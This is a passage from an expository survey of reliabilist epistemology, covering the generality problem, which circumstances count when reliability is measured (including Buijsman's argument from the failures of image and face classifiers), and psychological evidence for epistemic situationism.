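James Beebe had proposed a statistical rule in 2004. His first condition is that all members of the relevant type solve the same kind of information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, in minds with the same basic capacities. But if a type meets this condition, so does the same type restricted to Wednesdays. Beebe therefore added a second condition. A feature F is statistically relevant to a type T if it changes the probability of a true belief, that is, if

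P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

A type is homogeneous if no further division of it is statistically relevant, and the type that matters for a belief is the broadest homogeneous one it belongs to. For the bird-watcher, this rule seems to pick the right type, "naming birds by sight in daylight". "Naming birds by sight" is too broad, because daylight raises her success rate from the average to 95 per cent. Adding "on a Wednesday" would make the type too narrow, because Wednesdays make no difference.

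Dutant and Olsson (2013) proved in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that it does not. Suppose the rule assigns the type T to a true belief. Let T+ be the cases in T that produce true beliefs. The success rate in T+ is 100 per cent by definition. If the rate in T were lower, T+ would divide T in a statistically relevant way, and T would not be homogeneous. So T must be perfectly reliable. By the same argument, a false belief must belong to a type with a success rate of zero. If the rule gives any answer, every true belief would therefore be justified and every false one unjustified.

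A faulty way of multiplying shows how this happens. Suppose a boy multiplies numbers by adding them. He gets 3 × 5 wrong, answering 8, but gets 2 × 2 right, answering 4. Consider all the multiplication problems that use two numbers from 1 to 9, counting 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 separately and giving each problem equal weight.

| Sums included | Number of sums | Number he gets right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
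| All sums | 81 | 1 | about 1% |
| Both numbers even | 16 | 1 | about 6% |
| Both even and below 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Both even, below 5 and equal | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Both numbers 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In every row the boy uses the same procedure on the same kind of problem, so every row meets Beebe's first condition. Each restriction raises the success rate, so each is relevant under the second condition. The narrowing ends only when 2 × 2 is left, where the boy is "perfectly reliable". The type can have any number of instances, since he could repeat that problem and be right every time. Yet he plainly can't multiply, and his belief that 2 × 2 is 4 is no better justified than his belief that 3 × 5 is 8.

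So we should not choose the conditions for judging a process by looking at where it succeeds. Almost any process, however bad, succeeds sometimes, and an ingenious person can find a description that fits only its successes. Daylight also raises the bird-watcher's success rate, but we have a reason to specify it that doesn't depend on her score, because she sees less detail in dim light, whatever the bird. We have no such reason to restrict the boy to twos, because he treats them exactly as he treats every other number. Likewise, a critic should not try to show that a process is bad by picking only the conditions in which it fails.

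Lyons's parameters raise a similar problem. He counts the size of the numbers as a parameter for multiplication by repeated addition, because larger numbers take longer. A boy who adds on his fingers is also slower with larger numbers. If his process type includes the setting "two and two", the type is perfectly reliable again. A defender of Lyons needs a reason to treat the numbers only as inputs to the boy's procedure, not as settings.

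### Repairs to the rule

Dutant and Olsson tried to save Beebe's rule by counting a division only if it changes the success rate by some minimum amount, say 10 percentage points. But separating the true beliefs from the false ones in a type with mixed results gives success rates of 100 and 0 per cent, and the type's original rate is always at least 50 points away from at least one of these. That division therefore still counts, unless the minimum is absurdly high.

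A better repair comes from the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon, from whom Beebe had borrowed the idea of homogeneity. Salmon was working on the reference-class problem in probability, which closely resembles the generality problem. On a frequency view of probability, a single event has a probability only as a member of some class, and it belongs to indefinitely many. A man's chance of living to 80 may be one figure among men of his age, another among smokers and a third among smokers who run marathons. Like Beebe, Salmon chose the broadest homogeneous class, but he also ruled out any division that mentions the outcome itself, a proviso Beebe had left out. Someone estimating the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn may look separately at draws made with the left hand, but not at draws of red balls.

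The proof no longer works with the proviso, since T+ mentions the truth of the belief. But Dutant and Olsson describe a man who calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is usually right near maples, and "near maples" doesn't mention whether his belief is true, so the proviso seems to allow it. He then counts as reliable, though his method is hopeless. "Both numbers are 2" satisfies the proviso in the same way.

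They trace the trouble to a difference between the two problems. A person betting on the boy's next answer should use the fact that the question is 2 × 2, because she wants the probability that he will be right this time. A theory of justification needs something other than that probability, since a bad method can be very likely to succeed in lucky surroundings.

They found more promise in restricting types to natural kinds, which would probably exclude nearness to maples. But different sciences divide the world differently, and there may still be more than one broadest type. Suppose a method of naming birds fails only when the bird is both distant and badly lit. A close sighting in good light then belongs to two homogeneous types, "in good light" and "close up", and neither includes the other. The type "in good light or close up" would cover both, but it is hardly a natural kind. In *A New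 Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, Kampa accepts that Dutant and Olsson refuted Beebe's version but thinks a different statistical rule can succeed.

### Whether people agree about types

Erik Olsson, one of the two critics of Beebe, prefers a return to everyday kinds. In *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (2011), he argued that part of the dispute is empirical. Conee and Feldman assume that people agree about whether Smith's belief is justified, and he takes them to predict that people would disagree about whether she formed it reliably, because they would have different types of process in mind. In *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016), he proposed a test. Two groups watch the same twenty or so film clips of people forming beliefs. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether it was reliably formed. Reliabilism fits the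 ordinary concept of justification if the two groups' answers largely match, but not if the first group agrees among themselves and the second group's answers vary widely.

Olsson's optimism came from work by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues in the 1970s. People who see a labrador could call it an animal, a dog or a labrador, but they overwhelmingly choose the middle level, "dog". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in one study, over 98 per cent of 540 responses used the same middle-level word for an object. Olsson suggested that people might settle on a middle level for belief-forming processes too.

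Martin Jönsson then tested this by showing people film clips of characters reaching various conclusions and asking how the characters had arrived at their beliefs. The viewers converged on the same verbs, even when the wording of the task didn't guide them. Their estimates of how reliable the processes were also correlated with their judgements about whether the beliefs were justified.

These results count against the prediction that people's typings are chaotic, but they don't solve the No-Distinction Problem. "He saw it" is a natural description of both the near and the distant view of the goat. People may also call a process reliable because its result strikes them as justified, which would be another explanation of the correlation. And observers can agree about what happened but be wrong. In one of Conee and Feldman's cases, Jones sees Smith get the briefest glimpse of a bird in poor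 light and decides that she can't know its species, but Smith recognised its song. A reliabilist assesses the process she used, whatever Jones or anyone else would have called it.

### Where a process begins

The question so far has been how to classify a process whose starting point we know. Weatherson (2012) argues in *The Temporal Generality Problem* that we often don't know it. A man travels from Michigan to a friend's apartment in New York. His last step completes a walk from the subway, a trip from the airport and the whole journey from Michigan. If he is good at finding his way on foot but bad at catching planes, the walk is a reliable process but the whole journey is not. The question of whether he arrived by a reliable process therefore has no answer.

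A better description of the last stage in forming a belief sometimes shows that the stage is unreliable. Suppose someone hears an astrologer say that Napoleon will win the 2013 American presidential election, believes it, and deduces that there will be an election in 2013. The deduction looks reliable on its own, even though the whole process that led to the conclusion is unreliable. Weatherson describes the last stage as drawing consequences from an unreliable belief, and doing that is unreliable.

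That answer doesn't work for his harder case. A woman looks at an accurate gauge, believes that it reads "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right. Each stage seems reliable, and the last one starts from beliefs that she formed reliably. But the whole process checks the gauge by trusting it, which is not a reliable way to check a gauge. Her conclusion results from both a short reliable process and a long unreliable one, so the simple theory makes it both justified and unjustified. Weatherson doesn't claim that this refutes reliabilism, but it does show that choosing the right kind for each process would not be enough. Lyons sets aside such questions about length as a different problem from his own.

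A related difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Matthew Frise, is that a type of process can become more reliable over time. Believing the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago, so reliabilists have to say which years count when they assess a belief formed this morning.

### Whether every theory has the problem

Michael Bishop argued in 2010 that other theories of justification share reliabilism's generality problem. His argument concerns reflective justification, in which a person is justified in a belief because she knows that she reached it by reasoning in a reliable way. Suppose that a doctor believes her patient is having a heart attack because she used a diagnostic rule that she knows is right nine times in ten. Any plausible theory should allow that this can justify her belief. But the patient is young, and she used the rule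 on a night shift in a small hospital. The rule may have a different success rate for young patients, on night shifts and in small hospitals, so the theory must explain why nine in ten is the figure that matters.

Kampa notes that Conee replied to Bishop in 2013. An evidentialist can resist part of the argument. On her view, the doctor's justification depends on all the doctor's evidence, which may include what the doctor knows about young patients and night shifts. The evidentialist needs an account of how such evidence supports a belief, and that account will face the reference-class problem. But she doesn't define justification as the reliability of a process, so unlike the usual reliabilist, she doesn't need to find the one correct type behind every justified belief, including Smith's belief about the maple.

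Goldman has questioned whether reliabilists need it either. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a friend watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. He can't say exactly how she grips the ball or picks her angle, but he can see that she has some way of shooting and that it is fairly reliable. This is convincing about Geraldine in her own gym, where the friend has seen many similar shots. It is less helpful for a single belief, because we still have to choose which cases count as similar. Someone who had watched the boy multiply only 2 × 2 could conclude, on the same grounds, that he has a reliable way of multiplying.

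## Which circumstances count when reliability is measured

Even if everyone agreed on the type of process Smith used to recognise her maple, a reliabilist would still have to decide which uses of that process to count. She might include every tree Smith has ever looked at, or every tree anyone has, or she might add trees that people could have looked at in fog or on a film set. The set she picks is the range of evaluation. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, divides this choice into which possible worlds to consider and which cases to count within them. Philosophers have argued a good deal about which worlds to consider, but most have assumed that every case in the chosen worlds counts.

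### The demon's victim

The argument about worlds grew out of the new evil demon problem, which Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in 1983. It concerns the double whom Sosa also discussed, who has a mental life exactly like yours but is deceived by a demon. When you see a fire and believe there is one, she has the same experience and the same belief, but in her world there is no fire, and her senses mislead her nearly every time. If reliability means success in the world where the thinker lives, your belief is justified and hers is not. Most people find that hard to accept, because she has done nothing differently from you.

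In his 1979 paper, Goldman leaned towards measuring reliability in the thinker's own world, and Lyons has defended that choice. The motive is that a process that works only in another world gets nobody the truth in this one. Defenders of this view have to explain away the sympathy people feel for the victim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so the victim, who knows less than you do, also has less evidence. Lyons notes that she still reasons well, since her inferences would mostly lead to the truth if they started from true beliefs. Others call her beliefs blameless but unjustified.

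Goldman took a similar view in 1988, when he distinguished strong from weak justification. A belief is strongly justified if it comes from a process that leads to the truth in the world where the believer uses it. It is weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer doesn't think so and has no way of finding out. The victim's beliefs are weakly justified.

Sosa objected in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* that weak justification is too easy to achieve. He imagined demons who throw dice to decide which beliefs to implant in a man, and who by an amazing coincidence give him a perfectly coherent set. The man believes he has a splitting headache when he feels no pain, and that a black lump of coal is in front of him when his experience is of a white snowball. His beliefs are weakly justified because he can't discover that they come from dice, but something has gone wrong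 inside him that has not gone wrong in the ordinary victim. Blamelessness therefore leaves out something important that the ordinary victim shares with us, which is a way of forming beliefs that would work well in our world.

### Judging the victim by other worlds

That suggests measuring her perception by its success in the actual world, an option Goldman had also mentioned in 1979. Perception is reliable here, so her beliefs count as justified. But if a demon is deceiving us too, perception is unreliable in the actual world, and nobody's perceptual beliefs count as justified in any world, even one where perception works perfectly. It is odd that the justification of people in that world should depend on whether we are deceived.

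In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", which are worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. We believe that the world contains lasting physical objects that cause our experiences. Perception is reliable in worlds like that, so the victim is justified, even if we turn out to be victims ourselves. The hardest case for this proposal is a community with bad general beliefs. If its members are convinced that dreams foretell the future, then trusting dreams is reliable in the worlds that fit their beliefs. Goldman must either say that they are justified in trusting dreams or explain why our general beliefs, rather than theirs, set the standard. His 1988 theory no longer used normal worlds.

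Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher who rejects reliabilism, read the 1986 theory slightly differently, as measuring success in worlds close to the thinker's own. In a chapter called *Reliabilism*, he argued that this doesn't help with processes that have only one output. For example, someone might believe that the speed of light is constant because he read it in a letter to a tabloid, where he believes everything he reads. The laws of physics are the same in all the close worlds, so a process defined narrowly enough to produce only this belief never fails in any of them, and its fault goes undetected. This extends the problem with Nelson's mathematical belief to the laws of nature.

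Sosa and Juan Comesaña declined to pick a single world. Sosa had earlier held that justification is relative to an environment, and Comesaña (2002) turned a later version of this idea into a claim about language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this view, "She is justified" can mean that her process is reliable in the actual world, which is true, or that it is reliable in her world, which is false. This explains why people are inclined to answer both yes and no. Michael Blome-Tillmann and Brian Ball have criticised the theory of meaning that Comesaña used.

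The double assessment also has trouble when the victim assesses her own belief. Like everyone, she uses "actual" for her own world. When she calls her belief about the fire justified, both readings refer to the demon's world, and her claim is false on both. She therefore can't truthfully call her belief justified, even though we can, which will disappoint anyone who wanted to defend her against the charge of believing badly.

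### Conditions that a process is made for

Lungs don't work under water, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. Plantinga applies the same idea to the mind in *Warrant: The Sober Truth*. His subject is warrant, by which he means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge when there is enough of it. A belief has warrant only if four things hold:

1. The faculties that produced it were working properly.
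2. They were working in an environment like the one for which God or evolution designed them.
3. The part of their design that produced the belief was aimed at truth, and not at comfort or survival.
4. The design was a good one, so that beliefs formed in accordance with it are likely to be true.

On a planet where subtle radiation interferes with memory, a healthy person's memory would not give her warrant. The demon's victim has no warrant either, because human perception was not designed for a world run by a demon. She may still be justified in some other sense.

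A design covers only some circumstances. In *Warrant: Objections and Refinements*, Plantinga points out that a radio should trip its circuit breaker in a moderate electrical surge, but that no particular behavior is correct for a radio under a steamroller. Similarly, his own cognitive design does not determine what he should believe on seeing something red just after a 300-foot fall. His theory therefore excludes extreme cases from the circumstances in which reliability is measured, without anyone having to list them.

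Cases on earth, in good light, are harder for Plantinga. In one, he parks his Chevrolet van in a space reserved for the football coach, whose staff tow it away and destroy it. Meanwhile, he has won another Chevrolet van in a raffle but hasn't heard. He believes that he owns a Chevrolet van, and he does, but he doesn't know it. If the staff had spared his van, he would have known it by the same use of the same faculties. His first account of warrant could not distinguish the two situations, because both take place in the environment for which his faculties were designed.

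Plantinga therefore distinguished the broad environment, with its light, air and stable objects, from the narrow one in which a person forms a particular belief. Both must be favourable for knowledge. He first defined a narrow environment as favourable if a belief formed there in that way would be true. Thomas Crisp used the fake barns to construct a counterexample. On a foggy morning, mist hides every façade nearby, and the driver can see only a real barn. A belief formed by looking would be true, but only because of the mist. Plantinga then tentatively proposed that the environment is favourable if it contains no fact that the driver cannot detect by that look and that would make the belief improbable when added to what the driver can detect. In the barn case there is such a fact, since the fakes in the neighbourhood outnumber the real barns. But whether they do depends on how large the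 neighbourhood is, which is the question Brandom asked about counties and states.

Peter Graham, who unlike Plantinga is a reliabilist, thinks a process's history determines which circumstances count. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, while its thumping noise is a by-product. Graham thinks perception has the function of producing true beliefs in the same way. Natural selection or learning kept it because it was reliable in certain conditions, and those are its normal conditions. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2020), he applies this to the demon's victim. A process that is working normally gives warrant in every world, provided it would be reliable in normal conditions. He also distinguishes two grades of warrant, so he can say that the victim has something worth having without treating her position as equal to ours.

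Jarrett Leplin also appeals to normal conditions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a process as reliable only if it would never produce a false belief under those conditions. Few human processes could pass that test unless "normal" excluded nearly everything that causes people to form false beliefs.

On Graham's view, whether the demon's victim has warrant depends on her history. If the demon captured her last week, her perception has the same history as ours, so she has warrant. If demons have always deceived her kind, her perception doesn't exist because it succeeded in finding the truth, so finding the truth doesn't seem to be its function. She then has no warrant, even though her experiences are exactly like those of the woman captured last week. The people who first thought the victim had warrant probably didn't consider how long she had been deceived.

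### Athena, Fortuna and the young birds

David Henderson and Terence Horgan (2006) go furthest from the thinker's surroundings. In *Transglobal Reliabilism*, they base objective justification on how reliable a process is across a wide range of possible worlds. As Buijsman reports their argument, the reliability we want from justification comes from refining a process in light of its successes and failures, and a process refined this way should work in many different worlds. The demon's victim is then justified, since hers is only one of the worlds in which perception might operate.

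An example of two women in a county of barn façades supports the proposal. Every yellow building in the county is a real barn. Athena has long experience of barns and identifies them by their general look. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that any yellow building is a barn. Henderson and Horgan expect us to agree that Athena is justified and Fortuna is not.

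Suppose the county has 10 yellow barns and 90 façades. Athena calls all 100 buildings barns and is right 10 per cent of the time. Fortuna calls only the yellow buildings barns and is always right. Both move to an ordinary county with 100 red barns and 20 yellow houses. Athena is right about all the barns, while Fortuna calls the 20 houses barns and is wrong every time. Anyone who judges the women by the first county alone must prefer Fortuna.

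In *Against transglobal reliabilism*, Graham (2014) accepts the verdicts but thinks the proposal demands too much. He developed his reply from comments on a book by Henderson and Horgan. Buijsman recounts two of its points. First, it would be hard to work out how reliable a process is over such a range of worlds. Second, much perception would fail the test. Some birds recognise a mate by the colour of its beak alone, and in Buijsman's version of the example, young birds recognise a parent by a red spot on its beak. This works very well in the nest, but painted cardboard can fool them in a laboratory, and in countless possible worlds other things have red spots. If such a bird has beliefs at all, it seems wrong to call them unjustified in the nest because of what might happen elsewhere.

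"Reliable across a wide range of worlds" also has no definite meaning until someone assigns weights to the worlds. A success rate weights each kind of case by how often it occurs within a world, but possible worlds don't themselves occur with any frequency. And for every world in which red spots belong to parents, we can describe another in which they belong to predators.

The table shows how each proposal applies to the four cases, assuming that nests far outnumber cardboard cut-outs, and ordinary barns far outnumber façades, in any range that covers a whole world.

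| Where success counts | Demon's victim | Athena | Fortuna | Young bird in the nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate surroundings | Unjustified | Unjustified | Justified | Justified |
| The whole world of use | Unjustified | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| The actual world | Justified | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| Goldman's normal worlds | Justified | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
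| Both worlds (Sosa, Comesaña) | Justified by our world, not by hers | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| Plantinga's design environment | No warrant | Too little warrant for knowledge | Probably no warrant | Warrant |
| Graham's normal conditions | Justified if her perception has the right history | Justified | Unjustified | Justified |
| Many possible worlds | Justified | Justified | Unjustified | Unjustified |

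Measuring reliability in the actual world or in normal worlds gives the usual verdict in every case, and measuring it in Graham's conditions does so for a recently captured victim. The verdicts differ if we change the birds' story. Suppose researchers fill the world's cliffs with cardboard cut-outs until most red-spotted beaks are cardboard, but leave one nest alone. If reliability is measured in the actual world, the process used by the young bird in that nest now mostly fails, so its belief about its own parent becomes unjustified because of cardboard it will never see. Graham can still call the belief justified, since the cut-outs played no part in how the process arose. This favours his view, provided someone can say what the normal conditions are.

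### Buijsman's argument from AI

Buijsman thinks that for some processes nobody can say this. His examples are computer programs, because researchers have measured their success in detail. He imagines a person who can't see a photograph but believes a program's report that it contains a dog. The program is a machine-learning system, which adjusted its own settings to fit a large set of examples with known answers. Its developers then tested it on examples they had held back, and it got more than 90 per cent right.

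That figure covers a small set of inputs. Buijsman argues that practically every such program is unreliable over all possible inputs, because most possible images are meaningless static and programs seldom have the option of answering "nonsense". Tiny alterations to a picture, sometimes to a single pixel, can also change the answer completely. In one case, such an alteration led a program to label a yellow bus an ostrich. Realistic pictures cause errors too. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues showed a vision model vehicles turned at different angles. It identified them perfectly in typical positions, but it mistook a scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned fire engine for a bobsleigh. It misclassified 97 per cent of all possible poses.

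Changes over time can make a program unreliable, just as an odd angle can. Programs that forecast demand for products worked well before the covid-19 pandemic, but their forecasts became badly wrong when people suddenly wanted masks and hand gel. Fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious went wrong in the same way.

But Buijsman says people surely do get justified beliefs from such programs, at least when they use them for the kinds of cases the programs handle well. In some narrow tasks, the programs do better than people. If the beliefs are justified but the process is unreliable over all possible inputs, reliability must be measured over a smaller range of inputs. He sees no deep difference between trusting a program and other ways of forming beliefs, so he applies the conclusion to all of them.

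A reliabilist might try to avoid this by describing the process more finely, as "believing the program about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that the leading solutions to the generality problem don't allow this description. The person's evidence is always the program's report, and her mind handles every report in the same way. Only Beebe's statistical rule would divide the process further, but it would divide it too finely.

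A better reply for the reliabilist is that, on the frequency reading, only cases that actually happen count, and hardly anyone feeds a program static or overturned fire engines. The program may then be reliable over the whole world, without our having to restrict the circumstances to a local range. This reply seems good enough for ordinary photographs, and it makes the 97 per cent figure largely irrelevant to whether the program is reliable on them.

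Measuring reliability across all the inputs a program is meant for and used on doesn't work for face classification. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that the accuracy of programs for classifying faces as male or female differed between groups by up to 34.4 percentage points, from 65.3 per cent for darker-skinned women to 99.7 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Developers meant such programs for everybody, and people used them on everybody. If half the faces come from each of these two groups, overall accuracy is 82.5 per cent. By the 80 per cent threshold used for the bird-watcher, every belief based on the program is justified, including those about the women, for whom it is wrong more than a third of the time. If the threshold is 90 per cent, no belief is justified, including those about the men, for whom it is nearly always right. Both results are unattractive, and they arise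 even though none of the inputs is unusual.

These figures are for programs from 2018 and 2019. The argument requires only a process that does well with one kind of case and badly with another, and Fortuna would also work as an example.

### What is normal for a program

The most obvious way to apply Graham's view to a program is to treat its training conditions as its normal conditions, since training gave it its function. Buijsman objects that training examples may leave out normal things. In 2018 researchers put black and white tape on a stop sign, and a vision system classified it as a sign giving a higher speed limit, although signs with tape on them are a normal part of a town. When a collection of examples includes no such signs, or only the faces of white men, we blame the collection for the program's errors. We don't attribute them to the program having left its normal environment.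 Many programs have no equivalent of the nest where a young bird's process works as it should.

Designers' intentions are the other candidate. They give the right result for the stop sign, because the designers of a self-driving car intend it to read signs with tape on them. But intentions can be too broad or too narrow. If a designer meant her program for every kind of picture and it works only on cats, judging it by her intentions would make even beliefs about cats unjustified. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could handle many tasks its designers had not intended, and Buijsman denies that people were unjustified in relying on it for those tasks just because its success was unexpected.

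The everyday sense of "normal" doesn't help either. Nearly all faces are normal in that sense, and the programs of 2018 did much worse on normal faces as a whole than on the faces of white men. Buijsman concludes that, on any of these readings of "normal", the conditions in which a process is dependable need not be the normal ones.

His objection to training data is strongest against a crude version of Graham's view, in which the training examples themselves define which conditions are normal. Graham could say instead that normal conditions are those the training was supposed to represent, but then only the designers could tell us which conditions those are.

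### Similar inputs and similar beliefs

Buijsman's own proposal is to measure the reliability of the process behind a belief by looking at cases that resemble that belief in two respects.

The first is the input. For a photograph of one man's face, we look at other faces that differ from it only a little. Computer scientists have ways of measuring such differences. One that Buijsman cites takes each feature k of two inputs, x and x′, divides the difference between them by the typical spread of that feature, and adds up the results:

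distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / spreadₖ

Suppose a bank's program judges loan applicants by age and income, and the typical spread is 10 years for age and £10,000 for income. If two applicants are 2 years and £5,000 apart, we divide each difference by its typical spread and add the results, which gives a distance of 0.2 + 0.5, or 0.7. Without the division, the difference in income would almost entirely determine the distance. Buijsman also limits the changes to plausible ones, so a face with a third eye doesn't count.

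The second is the content of the belief. If the program reports a hammer, we want to know how reliable it is with hammers. A 2021 study that Buijsman cites found vision models good at recognising hammers, teapots and cats but bad at screens and printers. We should count both the cases in which the program reports a hammer and those in which it should. Otherwise a program that reported one hammer correctly and missed the next ninety-nine would have a perfect score.

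Buijsman compares this with safety, a condition that Williamson places on knowledge. A person is safe from error in believing something if there is no close case in which she believes it falsely. Because Buijsman is writing about justification, he requires only that most close cases be free of error. His range of cases is probably wider than the one that safety requires.

Buijsman adds that the process must not be reliable by accident. On this proposal, the boy who multiplies by adding fails because the range includes problems close to 2 × 2, which he gets wrong. Fortuna fails if the range includes barns of other colours. If it doesn't, she still fails, because her success is luck. Athena passes in a small county of façades, but Buijsman accepts that she fails if the façades extend so far and vary so much that they fill the whole range. He says her process then systematically misrepresents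 the place where she lives, rather than failing through bad luck. The same description fits the demon's victim. Buijsman means his proposal to work with any answer about which world to look in, but the victim's case shows that much still depends on that answer.

### Width, similarity and accident

Buijsman gives no figure for how wide the range should be. If it is too narrow, a few façades are enough to make Athena unjustified, and if it is too wide, it includes cardboard cut-outs and the young bird is unjustified. Both limits come from verdicts we had already reached about Athena and the bird, so they give little guidance on a new process for which we have no verdict. With the face program, widening the range from one white man's face until it includes the two groups equally lowers the score from 99.7 to 82.5 per cent, so the score would fall below a threshold of 90 somewhere on the way.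 Buijsman insists that nobody may fix the range by looking at where the process succeeds, but he has not said what should fix it.

The measure of similarity matters just as much. A picture of an upright school bus and one of the same bus on its side are very different pixel by pixel, so the second may fall outside the range, in which case the 2019 model is reliable about the first. A person sees the same bus at two angles. If that similarity is the one that counts, the model's failures are inside the range, and its report of a bus may be unjustified even though the bus was upright and the report was correct.

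Buijsman's use of plausibility brings back the idea he had put aside. He says that we shouldn't change the red spot when we test the bird, because its process uses red. Yet he allows the colour of the barns to change, though Fortuna's process uses yellow in the same way. The difference must be that barns plausibly come in other colours and parents' spots don't. That is true, but it is a fact about barns and birds in their usual surroundings, so a theorist who relies on it has already decided which surroundings are usual.

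Some reliabilists welcome freedom in choosing which beliefs count as similar. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025), a draft paper, holds that a belief's justification depends on whether similar beliefs are or would be true. It uses a flexible notion of similarity to explain defeat, in which new evidence takes away a belief's justification. The draft also reports a drawback, which is that the flexible notion makes some beliefs justified when the believer has acquired excellent evidence for them but ignored it. A critic may also wonder what stops a reliabilist from adjusting similarity to make any belief count as justified.

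Buijsman leaves explaining "non-accidental" for future work, though his treatment of Fortuna relies on the term whenever the range consists only of places like her county. Plantinga gives a good example of what the term must exclude. A burst of cosmic rays damages a man's brain, so that whenever he hears the word "prime" he picks a number below 100,000 at random and believes that it isn't prime. About 90 per cent of those numbers aren't prime, so the process is quite reliable, and it stays reliable for numbers close to any he picks. But when it leads him to believe, correctly, that 91 is not prime, his belief has little or no warrant.

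According to Plantinga, such a belief is true by accident from the standpoint of the mind's design plan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* sets out this explanation in connection with his work with Kenneth Boyce. Buijsman can't simply apply it to programs. If the plan is what the designers intended, GPT-3's unexpected successes were accidental and people were unjustified in relying on them, which he denies. He suggests instead that a process is non-accidentally reliable where natural selection, learning or training has adjusted it to succeed. The face program was adjusted to succeed on white men, because its training examples included many of them. The training data therefore help to determine which successes count as luck, although he would not let them determine what is normal. They do so less clearly for GPT-3, which was trained to predict the next piece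 of a text. Whether that training adjusted it to translate, or to do something else that happened to make it translate well, depends on how finely we describe what it learned.

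## Psychological evidence that success varies with small changes of situation

We would expect most of the conditions discussed so far to matter. People name birds less well at dusk, and a county full of façades would fool almost any driver. But psychologists have found that people's success can also vary with seemingly trivial things, such as whether they have just been doing a crossword. Some philosophers conclude that people lack the broad abilities that virtue epistemologists ascribe to them, a claim known as epistemic situationism.

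### From character to cognition

Situationism began in social psychology as the view that situations explain more of people's behaviour, and personality less, than we would expect. In the late 1990s the American philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used it to argue against virtue ethics, which assumes that an honest person is honest in all sorts of situations. Psychologists had found that people behave fairly consistently in very similar situations, but often inconsistently in situations that differ in seemingly minor ways. Doris concluded that the evidence mostly supports "local" traits. Turri, in *Epistemic situationism and cognitive ability*, illustrates such traits with a student who behaves honestly in multiple-choice final exams. Her behaviour is evidence that she is honest in such exams, but not that she is honest about her taxes.

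In *Vicious minds*, Olin and Doris (2014) extended the challenge to virtue epistemology. They argued that trivial changes of context affect how well people think, just as they affect how well people behave. If epistemic virtue requires reliability, they said, we have reason to doubt that humans are capable of it.

This evidence most easily challenges virtue responsibilists, who explain knowledge by traits of intellectual character that a person cultivates over time, such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage. Linda Zagzebski, the best-known of them, defines knowledge as true belief that arises from acts of intellectual virtue. Someone who lacks a virtue can still perform such an act by doing what a virtuous person would do from the same motive. In *Epistemic Situationism*, Alfano asks what would lead people to perform all the acts that knowledge requires if most people are open-minded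 only when they are in a good mood.

Virtue reliabilists such as Sosa and Greco don't need traits of this kind. However closed-minded a man is, he can know that a colleague is at the party if he has good eyesight. To threaten virtue reliabilism, Olin and Doris needed evidence that perception, memory and judgement themselves vary with trivial changes of situation.

### Crosswords, backpacks and hallways

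Turri lists several of the findings they use. People are less likely to recognise a face after working on difficult crosswords than after reading. They overestimate distances and upward slopes when they are tired or carrying heavy equipment, and they judge distances less accurately in a hallway than in a field. They are more likely to accept a written claim if it is easy to read, and more likely to believe someone who speaks quickly. They also expect shares with easily pronounced names to do better than others.

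In Sosa's terms, the hallway is part of the person's situation, and tiredness is part of their shape. His account already allows for failures due to either. It is surprising that such ordinary conditions cause them, since nobody would think of a hallway as a hostile environment for judging distance.

These findings show that success rates differ between conditions, but they do not yet show that people are unreliable. Suppose a woman recognises 90 per cent of familiar faces after reading and 84 per cent after a crossword. An experiment with enough participants would detect the difference, but both figures are above the 80 per cent threshold used for the bird-watcher. Suppose instead that her rate after a crossword is 60 per cent. She is unreliable at those times, but if they make up only a tenth of her encounters, her overall rate is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60, or 87 per cent. Olin and Doris therefore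 need evidence of either large drops in common conditions or many small drops that add up. They could fairly reply that psychologists have probably found only a fraction of the influences on success.

Whether these effects make someone unreliable also depends on how high a success rate reliability requires. Alfano notes that reliabilists often discuss thresholds above 90 per cent, and that Goldman considered 99 per cent in 1986 without settling on it. At 99 per cent, a very small effect would make someone unreliable, but so would ordinary carelessness.

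A difference between averages also doesn't show how the effect is spread across people. If a group's average falls from 90 to 80 per cent after crosswords, everyone may have lost 10 points, or one person in five may have lost 50 points and the rest nothing. In the second case, crosswords don't affect the ability of four people in five to recognise faces.

### Saying which line is longer

Alfano relies partly on much older experiments, in which psychologists did report how individuals differed. In the early 1950s Solomon Asch asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines, a task with an obvious answer. Each volunteer sat with a group who secretly worked for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Many volunteers went along with them. Alfano infers that people are not intellectually courageous, or at best are courageous unless at least three others unanimously disagree with them.

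Axtell (2017) objects in *Thinking Twice about Virtue and Vice* that this leaves out half of what Asch found. About a quarter of the volunteers never agreed with the majority's errors, while some others agreed nearly every time. Volunteers mostly went on as they had started, whether independent or conforming. Asch considered these differences between people as important as the pressure to conform.

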